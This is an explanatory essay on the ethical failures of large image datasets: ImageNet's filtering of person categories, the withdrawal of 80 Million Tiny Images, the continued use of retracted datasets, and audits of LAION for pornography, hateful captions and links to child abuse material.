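Yang and colleagues put the person categories through two filters, the first of which kept only "safe" words. Twelve graduate students from four countries went through a spreadsheet of words and definitions and marked each entry as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive words were slurs and profanity. Sensitive words could hurt if misapplied, and included nationalities, religions, political parties, sexual orientations and anything a person would not like to be called. Every entry started out marked offensive, and the students had instructions to reject a word if they could think of any reason against it. This process removed "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as well as the slurs.

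The other filter was imageability, which psychologists define as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Workers on Mechanical Turk rated each remaining word from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The team used twenty control words with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", to screen out careless raters. They collected ratings for each word until the last three all fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones, then averaged them all. This took about nine ratings per word. "Rock star" scored 4.86, "cashier" 4.20, "bookworm" 3.77 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The median was 2.60, and the team set the cut-off at 4.

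| | Person categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Removed as offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Removed for imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

ImageNet released the repaired dataset in 2021 with 19,167 categories, 2,674 fewer than before. That reduction agrees with the table, but ImageNet's release notice (2021) gives the number removed as 2,702 and does not explain the difference.

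The team chose the cut-off of 4 by judgement after looking through the results, and they invite others to change it. They also acknowledged the measure's faults. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, probably because raters thought of a particular daughter, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 while "peasant" scored 3.36, a difference that reflects the raters' vocabulary more than anything about peasants. The team wondered whether "basketball player" and "bridegroom" should stay in.

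The pictures also showed some groups more than others. Yang and colleagues had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures from 139 of the surviving categories. On average, only 6.2% of a category's pictures were labelled as showing dark skin, but the figure was 66.4% for "rapper" and 51.9% for "first lady", most of whose pictures showed Michelle Obama. The team decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, since a wrong guess about someone's gender could distress that person. They proposed an online tool that would balance a category by leaving out some pictures of the larger groups.

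### Blurring the faces

The repair did not change the 1,000 contest categories, but many people also appear in those pictures, including ones of barber chairs and beer bottles. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector over 1.43 million contest images and paid workers to correct its mistakes. They added the human check because face detectors work less well on some groups of people, who would otherwise have had less privacy. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the images.

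They then trained 15 networks on the original pictures and again on pictures with blurred faces, testing each on pictures of the same kind. Blurring lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on a network's first guess and by 0.4 points when it had five guesses. The loss was much larger where the face overlaps the object, with five-guess accuracy falling by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. Networks trained on blurred pictures did about as well as the others when the team adapted them to new tasks, even describing faces.

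Blurring had little downside, but it also gives limited protection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a person may still be recognisable from height or clothing. In the VentureBeat article *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, the dataset's makers said they planned to withdraw the unblurred contest set, but Luccioni and Crawford found in 2024 that the website still offered both versions. The blurring also covers only the contest set. In the full dataset, Luccioni and Crawford found thousands of identifiable people, some of them children.

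### What stayed in

Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from removed categories in the repaired version. These remained because many ImageNet pictures were in more than one category, and the team had deleted categories without checking where else their pictures appeared. Some of the remaining labels are harmless, such as "singer" for a picture from "songstress". Others are worse, such as "G-string" for pictures from "cover girl" and "bosom" for pictures from "lover". The leftover pictures amount to about 2.5% of the roughly one million that the repair should have removed.

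The 158 remaining categories also have problems. "Model" consists mostly of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" includes people photographed while dozing on trains, as well as some animals. The pictures in "legal representative" all show men in business suits.

Luccioni and Crawford blame this partly on the idea of safety, which they say the 2020 repair never defined. The students' instructions did define it, but only for words. Luccioni and Crawford also describe the students as judging images, when the students saw only a list of words. "Sleeper" is an inoffensive word, and nobody at that stage had to consider whether a sleeping passenger would want to be in the dataset.

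### Can a picture show who someone is?

Luccioni and Crawford see a mistake that better filtering would not fix, which they call automated essentialism. Words such as "mother", "stranger" or "assistant professor" describe a relationship or a history, but a photograph records only how someone looked at one moment. An annotator with only the photograph must guess from what it shows, such as a child in a woman's arms, and the dataset then stores the guess as a fact about her. She has no say in the label, and a model trained on many such guesses will make similar ones about other people. Crawford and Paglen had already compared this to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from the face.

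Imageability does not help because it measures whether a word brings a picture to mind, whereas a classifier has to get from a picture to a word. Yang and colleagues also noticed this mismatch but kept the measure as a stand-in because psychologists already had a tested procedure for it.

The repair team's own experiment suggests that a program can learn to recognise a category of people even when the category isn't visible. The team trained a network on 143 of the "safe" categories, and it was right 63.8% of the time on those that scored 4 or more for imageability and 53.0% of the time on the rest. The gap is modest, and there were striking exceptions. The network got 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures that search engines returned for the word showed artefacts.

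The charge of essentialism is weaker for other categories. Yang and colleagues suggest that a pool's safety system might have good reason to identify swimmers. The label "scuba diver" describes what someone is visibly doing, and it is hard to see what essence it imposes on them. Luccioni and Crawford would object that the noun still sorts people into types, and they ask why a person hanging up laundry should be a "washerwoman". But this is an objection to the wording, and the repair team had already suggested replacing "basketball player" with a label for a person interacting with a basketball. A similar change would not hurt a pool alarm, which needs to detect somebody motionless in the water. "Philanthropist" and "stranger" cannot be reworded this way, and the charge holds for them.

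Whether to label people's gender and skin colour is a difficult question. Luccioni and Crawford call it inherently problematic to label a person's identity from a picture without consent, but the repair team needed such labels to find the 6.2% figure, and Buolamwini and Gebru had to sort faces by skin type and gender to audit face datasets. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose paid participants agreed to take part and gave their own age and gender. This is a good model for new datasets, but it doesn't help researchers check the millions of pictures they have already collected from people they cannot ask. For those pictures, making rough guesses and keeping them unpublished, as the repair team did, seems better than not checking.

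Consent is a separate issue from how people are labeled. A person labeled "swimmer" may not object to the label but still not want their photo in ImageNet.

### Which version people use

Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 models from timm, a large public library of pretrained vision models, and only one used the repaired version. Another 24 used the 2011 release, and 38 used companies' internal copies. Of those 38, 32 used Google's copy, which has the 2011 categories plus "picture" and "bleacher", and 6 used Microsoft's, which keeps the categories that the repair removed. The last two models used a reduced version that leaves out categories with few pictures.

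Only 20 of the models were newer than the repaired release, so one in 20 is a fairer figure than one in 65, though it is still very low. The survey does not establish why, but convenience probably explains much of it. File-sharing sites still carried old copies, and a laboratory that already has the 2011 version can keep using it to compare new models with its earlier ones. The survey covers only public models, so it does not show what commercial systems use.

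It is also unclear how much harm the old categories do at this stage. Developers often train a network on the full dataset and then retrain it on the 1,000 contest categories, replacing the part that outputs labels, so the finished model cannot label anyone a "loser". Luccioni argues in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that associations learned from the old categories remain elsewhere in the network and can affect uses such as predictive policing, but the essay offers no experiment to support this.

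Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use several versions of the dataset. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) trained a network from scratch on the repaired release and gives that release's exact image and category counts. *Thicker and Quicker* (2025) used a processed variant with 10,450 categories. *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* (2025) describes its training data as about 16 million images in 22,000 categories. The category count matches the unrepaired dataset, but the image count matches no official release. These examples show that the repaired version has some users, but not how common each version is.

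Much research never uses the full dataset. According to *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026), the contest set remains the standard for training and testing vision models, partly because the full dataset is hard to get. The contest set also exists in private variants. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used a local copy with the 2010 contest's categories and its own random split into training and test pictures. In July 2026, the latest news on ImageNet's homepage was still the March 2021 update.

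The old person categories also reach new research through models that others trained years ago. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a benchmark from September 2026, tests at least nine models that were first trained on the full dataset. Seven of them belong to families that the 2024 survey traced to the 2011 release or to Google's copy of it.

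## 80 Million Tiny Images: slurs as labels and the limits of withdrawal

80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University built shortly before ImageNet, also took its labels from WordNet's nouns. ImageNet's makers paid people to check the images that search engines returned, but the Tiny Images researchers kept nearly all of them, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They withdrew the dataset in 2020, after critics found slurs among its labels.

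### Seventy-five thousand searches

*80 million tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2008) tested how well a computer could recognise pictures by comparison alone. Given a new picture, the program found the 80 most similar ones in the collection and counted their labels as votes. It pooled the votes using WordNet's hierarchy, so a picture labelled "taxi driver" also counted towards "person". If the collection was large enough, the wrong labels would mostly cancel out.

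Using thumbnails made a collection that large practical. Torralba and colleagues first tested people on photographs of kitchens, coasts, streets and other scenes, and found that people named more than 80% of them correctly at 32 by 32 pixels in colour. At that resolution, the whole collection fitted on one hard disk.

A script then sent each of WordNet's 75,846 non-abstract nouns to seven image search engines and downloaded the results, up to 3,000 pictures per noun. This took eight months and collected 97,245,098 pictures. Software removed blank images and duplicates under the same noun, which left 79,302,017 pictures under 75,062 nouns.

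The team hand-labelled only 3,526 pictures, to measure how noisy the labels were. Accuracy fell after roughly the hundredth search result, then levelled off at about 44%. ImageNet's makers judged this rival collection to be even less clean. Torralba and colleagues knew of methods for cleaning search results but considered them impractical for so many pictures, and they showed that recognition worked reasonably well without them.

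A label in Tiny Images is therefore a search term. A picture could be labelled with a slur because a search engine returned it when the script searched for that slur. In ImageNet, several annotators had to agree before a stranger was labelled a "snob". The accuracy check on Tiny Images offered no protection, because it measured whether a picture matched its word, and no picture is a correct match for a slur.

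The word list was never secret, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* puts the dataset's citations at more than 1,700 by 2020. Yet nobody objected for twelve years. The voting method gave users little reason to read individual labels, and many researchers knew the pictures only through CIFAR-10, a small subset with new labels. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, offer hypotheses for the similar delay over ImageNet: the public had become more worried about machine learning, critical papers had become easier to publish, and researchers had come to expect more of dataset makers. They also point out that ImageNet's labels would already have been offensive in 2009, so a change in what people find insulting cannot explain the delay. Such a change cannot explain the delay over Tiny Images either.

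### What the audit found

In June 2020, Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, released their audit in *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020). They went through the label list and counted the pictures under a selection of offensive nouns. According to VentureBeat, nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Anyone with a copy of the dataset could repeat this part of the audit, which required no model and little interpretation.

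They found the same inheritance in Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures in about 11,000 categories. It still had at least 315 of the 1,593 person categories that ImageNet's team had marked for removal as offensive or sensitive, among them "bad person", "fornicatress" and "mamma's boy". Not all of the 315 are slurs. They include "orphan", which ImageNet's students had rejected only as a precaution.

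The rest of the audit was a census of ImageNet's contest set. Prabhu and Birhane could not examine every one of its more than 1.3 million pictures, so they used models to choose which ones to examine.

1. Face-analysis models counted the people in each category and guessed their ages and genders.
2. Another model scored every picture for sexual content. Prabhu and Birhane averaged the scores within each category and compared the averages with the gender estimates. Five categories stood out: bikini, miniskirt, brassiere and two kinds of maillot (a one-piece swimsuit).
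3. Five volunteers went through the roughly 7,000 pictures in those categories. They looked for pornography, exposed genitals, photographs taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic photographs taken on beaches.

The volunteers all agreed on 61 pictures, although the paper gives the number as 62 in places. Of these, 24 were beach photographs in the bikini category. The audit found the up-skirt photographs in ImageNet, not in Tiny Images as VentureBeat reported.

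The true number is probably higher than 61. A handful of explicit pictures among a thousand harmless ones barely changes a category's average, so the method could easily miss them, and the volunteers did not systematically search the other 995 categories. Prabhu and Birhane mention one such picture, an explicit photograph by the artist Nobuyoshi Araki in the kimono category. The count also excludes any picture on which the volunteers disagreed. Some of the 61 may have been counted wrongly, because a photograph does not always show whether the woman in it knew about the camera.

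The count of people is also too low. One model detected 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures, or about 6% of the set. The later study that blurred ImageNet's faces had workers correct the detector's mistakes, and it found faces in nearly three times as many pictures.

The estimates of age and gender are weaker still. Prabhu and Birhane compared two models across the categories. The models' counts of people correlated at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their gender scores did so at only 0.72 and their age estimates at 0.57. They take this as further evidence that such models are unreliable. They also call classifying gender from appearance "scientifically flawed" and acknowledge the paradox of using it in an ethical audit.

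### Consent and copyright

The slurs got most of the attention, but Prabhu and Birhane care at least as much about consent. Medical researchers have had to obtain informed consent since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and psychologists follow similar rules, including for photographs. Dataset makers collected millions of pictures of people without asking them. Torralba and colleagues had noted that 23% of their pictures contained people, or about 18 million.

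Prabhu and Birhane reject the common defence that pictures without names are anonymous, because a face can itself identify someone. Using commercial face search engines, they easily identified people in ImageNet's pictures, most of them women, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They told the dataset's curators but published no details, for fear of drawing attention to the victims. The danger is smaller for Tiny Images, where a face may occupy only a few pixels, but Torralba and colleagues cite studies in which people could recognise a face from 16 by 16 pixels, so some risk remains.

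Another defence is that the pictures carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse a work on stated terms. Google's Open Images relies on such licences. The copyright owner, usually the photographer, grants the licence, which gives permission to copy the photograph. The person in the photograph has typically signed nothing and may not know that it is online. In 2007 a dispute of this kind arose over a schoolgirl whose licensed photograph appeared in Virgin Mobile's advertising. Prabhu and Birhane found photographs of children in Open Images and confirmed with the person who had uploaded them that there had been no consent. They also quote Creative Commons' statement that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

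This argument shows that a licence alone doesn't make it acceptable to use a stranger's picture, but not that every use needs consent. Using a crowd scene to teach a program what a street looks like seems less serious than labelling a close-up of someone with a slur. Prabhu and Birhane do not say which uses need consent. If every use did, nobody could build a collection like Tiny Images. They might accept that, since they doubt that "Big Data" can ever serve marginalised people.

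They weigh several remedies:

- Makers could delete the offending pictures and pay people to pose for new ones. Prabhu and Birhane worry that only rich institutions could afford this and that most of the people who posed would be poor.
- Makers could blur faces, as ImageNet's team did a year later.
- Researchers could train models on synthetic pictures. This fits badly with another of the paper's arguments, which compares art made with ImageNet-trained models to blood diamonds because it profits from pictures taken without consent. Training pictures generated by the same models would have the same defect.
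- Makers could instruct annotators to reject unethical pictures. That might have helped ImageNet, but Tiny Images had no annotators to instruct.
- Makers could publish an "audit card" with each dataset, listing its goals, its methods and its known faults.

Above all, they want ethics boards to review large datasets before anyone builds them. Peng and colleagues think such boards are an imperfect fit for this kind of research. Review can also fail, as it did in one of their cases, where the makers of a video dataset at Duke University broke their ethics board's guidelines.

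### The withdrawal letter

Prabhu and Birhane had asked for the offensive categories to be removed. On 29 June 2020, after the press had reported on the audit, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman withdrew the whole dataset. In their letter, quoted by Fox News, they acknowledged "some derogatory terms as categories and offensive images". They apologised and asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. According to Gizmodo, they also said they would not put it back online.

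The letter gave both ethical and practical reasons for the withdrawal. It said that offensive material "alienates an important part of our community", contributes to bias in AI systems and hurts efforts to make the field inclusive. It also said that manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of all such material, because the dataset was too large and its images were too small.

The practical reason for withdrawal does not apply to the labels. Anyone could have deleted the slurs from a list of words, much as ImageNet's team had done with its person categories. Offensive pictures filed under innocent words are harder to remove because somebody has to look at them. But 79 million pictures is about half the number of candidates that ImageNet's workers went through, so the obstacle was more the expense of checking them than whether it could be done. It is also odd for the team to argue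 that the images were too small to inspect, since it had chosen thumbnails because people could recognise what was in them. However, people who can tell a kitchen from a coast four times out of five could still miss a voyeuristic photograph. Withdrawal was reasonable given how little the makers knew about the contents.

Tiny Images' creators did not cite lack of consent as a reason for withdrawing it. This omission matters for derived datasets, which had dropped the slurs but kept people's pictures.

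### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew two small datasets from Tiny Images and gave the pictures new labels. Krizhevsky describes both in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures in ten categories, such as airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number in a hundred categories, five of which are baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Those five have 600 pictures each, so 3,000 pictures are labelled as people.

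In March 2026 Krizhevsky's page still offered both for download. It named Tiny Images as the source and did not mention the withdrawal. Other copies exist, including one at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, which lists the licence as "Unclear".

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) lists the CIFAR datasets among those that nobody re-examined after their parent dataset was withdrawn. The objection to offensive labels is weak for CIFAR-10, which uses inoffensive labels such as "frog". The objection about consent does apply to the people in CIFAR-100, and to anyone who appears incidentally in CIFAR-10, such as a person standing beside a truck. Removing the five categories of people from CIFAR-100 would resolve most of the consent problem, but it would make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

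Krizhevsky's page also links to a file that matches CIFAR-100's pictures to their positions in Tiny Images. A researcher with a copy of Tiny Images could use the file to look up which search term had brought in each picture, including those of boys and women. If everyone had deleted their copies as the letter asked, nobody could do this. Withdrawal protects the people in a dataset partly by destroying evidence about how it was made. An archive open to auditors but not for training would avoid the worst of the conflict between protecting those people and keeping the evidence. Luccioni and colleagues propose a central repository that would archive datasets and record which ones their makers have withdrawn.

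### How researchers kept using retracted data

Peng and colleagues measured what happened after the retraction of two other datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of web photographs of "celebrities", some of whom were private individuals. DukeMTMC was video recorded on Duke University's campus for research on tracking people across several cameras. Their makers took both down in 2019, after an investigation by the artists Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. For comparison, the study included Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 face dataset that its makers had not withdrawn.

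The researchers listed the datasets and models that others had derived from each of the three, then gathered the papers that cited any of them. Peng read samples totaling 946 different papers and recorded whether each had used the data or only mentioned it.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
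| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derived datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |

The samples contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, the year after the retractions. Each sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so the totals were probably around 270 and 365. Peng and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives that were not on their list. However, some papers from early 2020 must have reported work that began before the retractions. The study covers only published research, so it cannot show what companies did with the data.

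Most of the continued use was through derived datasets. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown, at least 116 of which used derived versions. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for recognising the same person on different cameras. It remained free to download and suited surveillance research better than the original.

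MS-Celeb-1M also survived in its original form. Somebody uploaded it to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft removed it. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on it, which developers could download without ever handling the photographs. Only three of the repositories kept the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research.

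Users may not have known that anything was wrong. Microsoft told the press that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over", and the explanation for DukeMTMC appeared in a student newspaper. Users of Tiny Images were probably better informed, because it was the only one of the six fully or partly withdrawn datasets compared by Luccioni and colleagues whose makers publicly told researchers to stop using it. Yet Luccioni and colleagues found in 2022 that it was still circulating and that researchers were still using and citing it. Neither they nor Peng and colleagues counted the uses, so we can't tell how much the letter reduced them.

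It is also unclear whether the use of retracted datasets fell between 2020 and 2026, because there seems to be no count more recent than the one for 2020. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) still lists deprecated datasets among the problems researchers should anticipate.

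## LAION: pornography, hate speech and abuse material from the web

80 Million Tiny Images contains pictures found by searching the web for each noun on a list. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German nonprofit, instead collected pictures from web pages with their existing captions and used a model to discard captions that didn't fit. In August 2021 it released LAION-400M, which has 413,871,335 image-caption pairs. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, calls LAION-5B a "foundation dataset" for generative AI. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

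### A dataset without annotators

LAION wanted to make public the kind of training data that companies had kept private. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI trained it on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, collected by matching text to roughly 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI did not publish the pairs. LAION's paper, *LAION-400M* (2021), explains that no public dataset was large enough to train such a model from scratch.

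LAION used a score from CLIP in place of annotators. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, u, and a caption into another list of the same length, v. Training makes the lists point in similar directions when the picture and caption belong together, and in different directions when they do not. The score is the cosine similarity of the lists, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

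1. The team took pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web, and picked out images with alt-text. Alt-text is a description in a page's code that screen readers speak aloud to blind users.
2. They downloaded the images and dropped very short captions and very small files.
3. They scored each pair with CLIP and dropped every pair below 0.3.
4. They published a table that gives each picture's web address, caption, size and CLIP score, with a tag for sexual or otherwise unsafe content. Users had to download the pictures themselves.

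In the release announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) says that the team set the cut-off of 0.3 through human evaluation, and warns that the dataset is "non-curated" and not meant for real products.

For LAION-5B, the team lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that the filter still removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The project achieved its technical aim, in that models trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's CLIP on a wide range of tests. It was also much cheaper than ImageNet's checking by hand. LAION told donors that every $5,000 would add at least a billion pairs.

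### "Scale beats noise"

Alt-text makes poor captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of the rest had useless text, such as the word "blank". Many site owners also write alt-text to attract search engines, so it may be a string of keywords.

Dataset makers accepted this because they expected size to make up for it. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, call this belief "scale beats noise" and trace it to ALIGN, a Google model from the same year trained on more than a billion pairs with little filtering. In one of Google's experiments, a model trained on 3 million raw pairs did much worse than one trained on a cleaned dataset of the same size, but a model trained on 12 million raw pairs did better than both. Birhane, Prabhu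 and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, object that nobody else has replicated these experiments.

Even if the result holds, it covers only captions that are wrong in unrelated ways, whose errors can cancel out much as the wrong votes did in Tiny Images. But a pornographic picture matches a pornographic caption, so a similarity filter isn't designed to remove the pair. If thousands of web pages use the word "Latina" mainly to advertise pornography, adding more such pages will not correct the association.

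### The 2021 audit

LAION put a search page online with the dataset, and users soon complained that innocent searches returned pornography. In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe used the page to search for words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") and got pictures that clearly came from pornographic websites, some showing rape. Their searches for "school girl", "CEO" and "terrorist" returned stereotypes.

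The search page used CLIP to match words to pictures, so CLIP's own associations might have caused some of these results. The auditors therefore also found every caption that contained a chosen word and counted those where the caption or the picture's web address included a term from a short list of sexual words.

| Word in caption | Captions | Captions matching the list | Share | Matches that LAION had tagged "unlikely" to be unsafe |
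|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34.1% | 79% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28.2% | 38% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16.4% | 59% |

The percentages need caution because the list includes "hot" and "adult" alongside "porn", "sex" and "rape". A shop listing for a nun costume in adult sizes would count as a match. The paper doesn't say whether the terms had to be whole words. If not, "hot" would match every web address containing "photo" or "hotel", and "rape" would match "grape".

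Birhane and colleagues take the last column as evidence that LAION's safety tag was unreliable. It could equally mean that many of the matches were harmless, especially for "Desi". Running the same test on a neutral word such as "teacher" would have helped to separate these explanations by showing how often the list matches ordinary captions. Because people looked at the pictures, the audit shows that LAION-400M contained a good deal of pornography filed under everyday words for women, but not what share of the captions was pornographic.

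The auditors also tested the cut-off of 0.3. They gave CLIP a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. The one calling her an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, and the one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the flag scored 0.31, so LAION's filter would have kept only the second. The auditors attribute this to gender bias in CLIP, but the second caption's mention of her visible smile and orange suit may also have raised its score. A fairer test would have changed only the word "astronaut". In a similar test on Barack Obama's official portrait, a caption repeating the false claim that he was born in Kenya passed the filter, while a plain factual caption did not.

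Google's researchers cited the audit when they explained why Imagen, an image generator they had trained partly on LAION-400M, was not yet suitable for public use.

Schuhmann and colleagues tagged potentially offensive images in LAION-5B instead of removing them. Their classifier flagged 3% of the images as sexual or pornographic. They argue that tagging supports research on data curation and lets users decide what their task requires. They also "strongly recommend" using the dataset only for academic research. Auditors do need to see the bad material, but the same release served people who only wanted to train a model. One of the dataset's sponsors was Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The auditors had already criticised LAION for leaving such decisions to users, and suggested a licence that allowed only non-commercial research.

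They nevertheless praised LAION's openness, as the collections behind CLIP and ALIGN may have had the same faults and no outsider could check.

### The hate content rate

In the 2023 audit, Birhane, Prabhu and three colleagues asked whether a larger dataset also contains a larger share of hateful captions. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion image-text pairs. LAION-400M came in 32 files and LAION-2B-en in 128. The team drew 100,000 captions from each file, for samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million.

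They ran the captions through pysentimiento, an open-source classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely the caption is to be hateful, to target particular people and to be aggressive. The hate content rate at a threshold t is then:

HCR(t) = 100 × (number of captions with a score above t) / (number of captions in the sample)

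The main version of the measure compares the highest of a caption's three scores with a threshold of 0.5. A caption with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 therefore counts, but one with three scores of 0.4 does not.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate content rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
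| CLIP cut-off | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The paper's headline is a "nearly 12%" rise in hate content. This figure compares the lower end of the larger dataset's confidence interval with the upper end of the smaller dataset's, which gives (0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304, or about 12%. The measured rates give 0.046 / 0.298, or about 15%, so the headline figure is a cautious estimate of the relative increase.

The absolute increase is 0.046 percentage points, or 46 more flagged captions in every 100,000. If these rates hold across the full datasets, LAION-400M has about 1.2 million flagged captions and LAION-2B-en has about 8 million. Most of that growth comes from having more captions, since LAION-2B-en would have about 6.9 million even at LAION-400M's rate.

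The difference is too large to be a sampling accident, but dataset size may not be the cause. LAION lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two datasets, so the larger one includes pairs that the earlier filter would have rejected. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and also suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl, but they test neither explanation. LAION published a CLIP score for every pair, so they could have recalculated the rate for only the LAION-2B-en captions that scored at least 0.30. If the rate had fallen back to about 0.298%, the cut-off would have been the likely explanation. The study shows only that the larger of two datasets was slightly more hateful, which is weaker than its conclusion that "scale exacerbates hateful content".

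The classifier's scores are also open to doubt. In one of the paper's own examples, it gave a score of 0.902 for hatefulness to a headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Readers would disagree about whether that is hateful or ordinary partisan politics. So few captions are flagged that even a small error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, those mistakes would account for about a third of LAION-400M's rate. They would affect both datasets, so they weaken the absolute figures more than the comparison. Birhane and colleagues recommend repeating the study with other classifiers.

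Their finding that LAION's safety tag misses hateful captions depends less on exact rates. The tag judges only the picture. After they removed every pair the tag marked as unsafe, about 0.24% of the remaining captions in LAION-2B-en were still likely to be hateful. Some described sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures. A model learns from the caption as well as the picture, so a filter has to check both.

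### Child sexual abuse material

In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material. His study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), found "many hundreds" of known images, as well as new ones that outside organisations then verified. Notebookcheck's *Largest AI training image dataset taken offline* puts the number of suspected images at 3,226. The study confirmed 1,008 images as abuse material or likely abuse material, out of more than 5.8 billion links.

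According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers relied mainly on software that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with lists kept by child-protection organisations. They did not look at the images themselves. They reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

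LAION took its datasets down on 19 December, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) said that it had a zero tolerance policy for illegal content, that it had filtered for such material before release, and that its datasets contained only links, not images. According to 404 Media, public chats show that LAION's leaders had already known that such material might be in the data. A researcher who asked about illegal content was told that LAION had tried to remove it but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

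LAION complained in turn that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg reporter one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable because, while reporting the links to child-protection organisations could get the images taken off the web, only LAION could stop distributing the list of links. It would presumably have done so earlier if someone had told it.

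In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) had compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. The new dataset comes in two versions, one of which also leaves out most other sexual material. Users must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

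LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims that there were many thousands. But fingerprint matching can find only images that someone has already reported, so 2,236 is an upper bound only on the material known as of July 2024. LAION gives other dataset makers sounder advice when it concedes that current filters cannot guarantee protection on their own and recommends checking against lists of known fingerprints before release. It was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation when it withdrew LAION-5B, so it might have made this check sooner.

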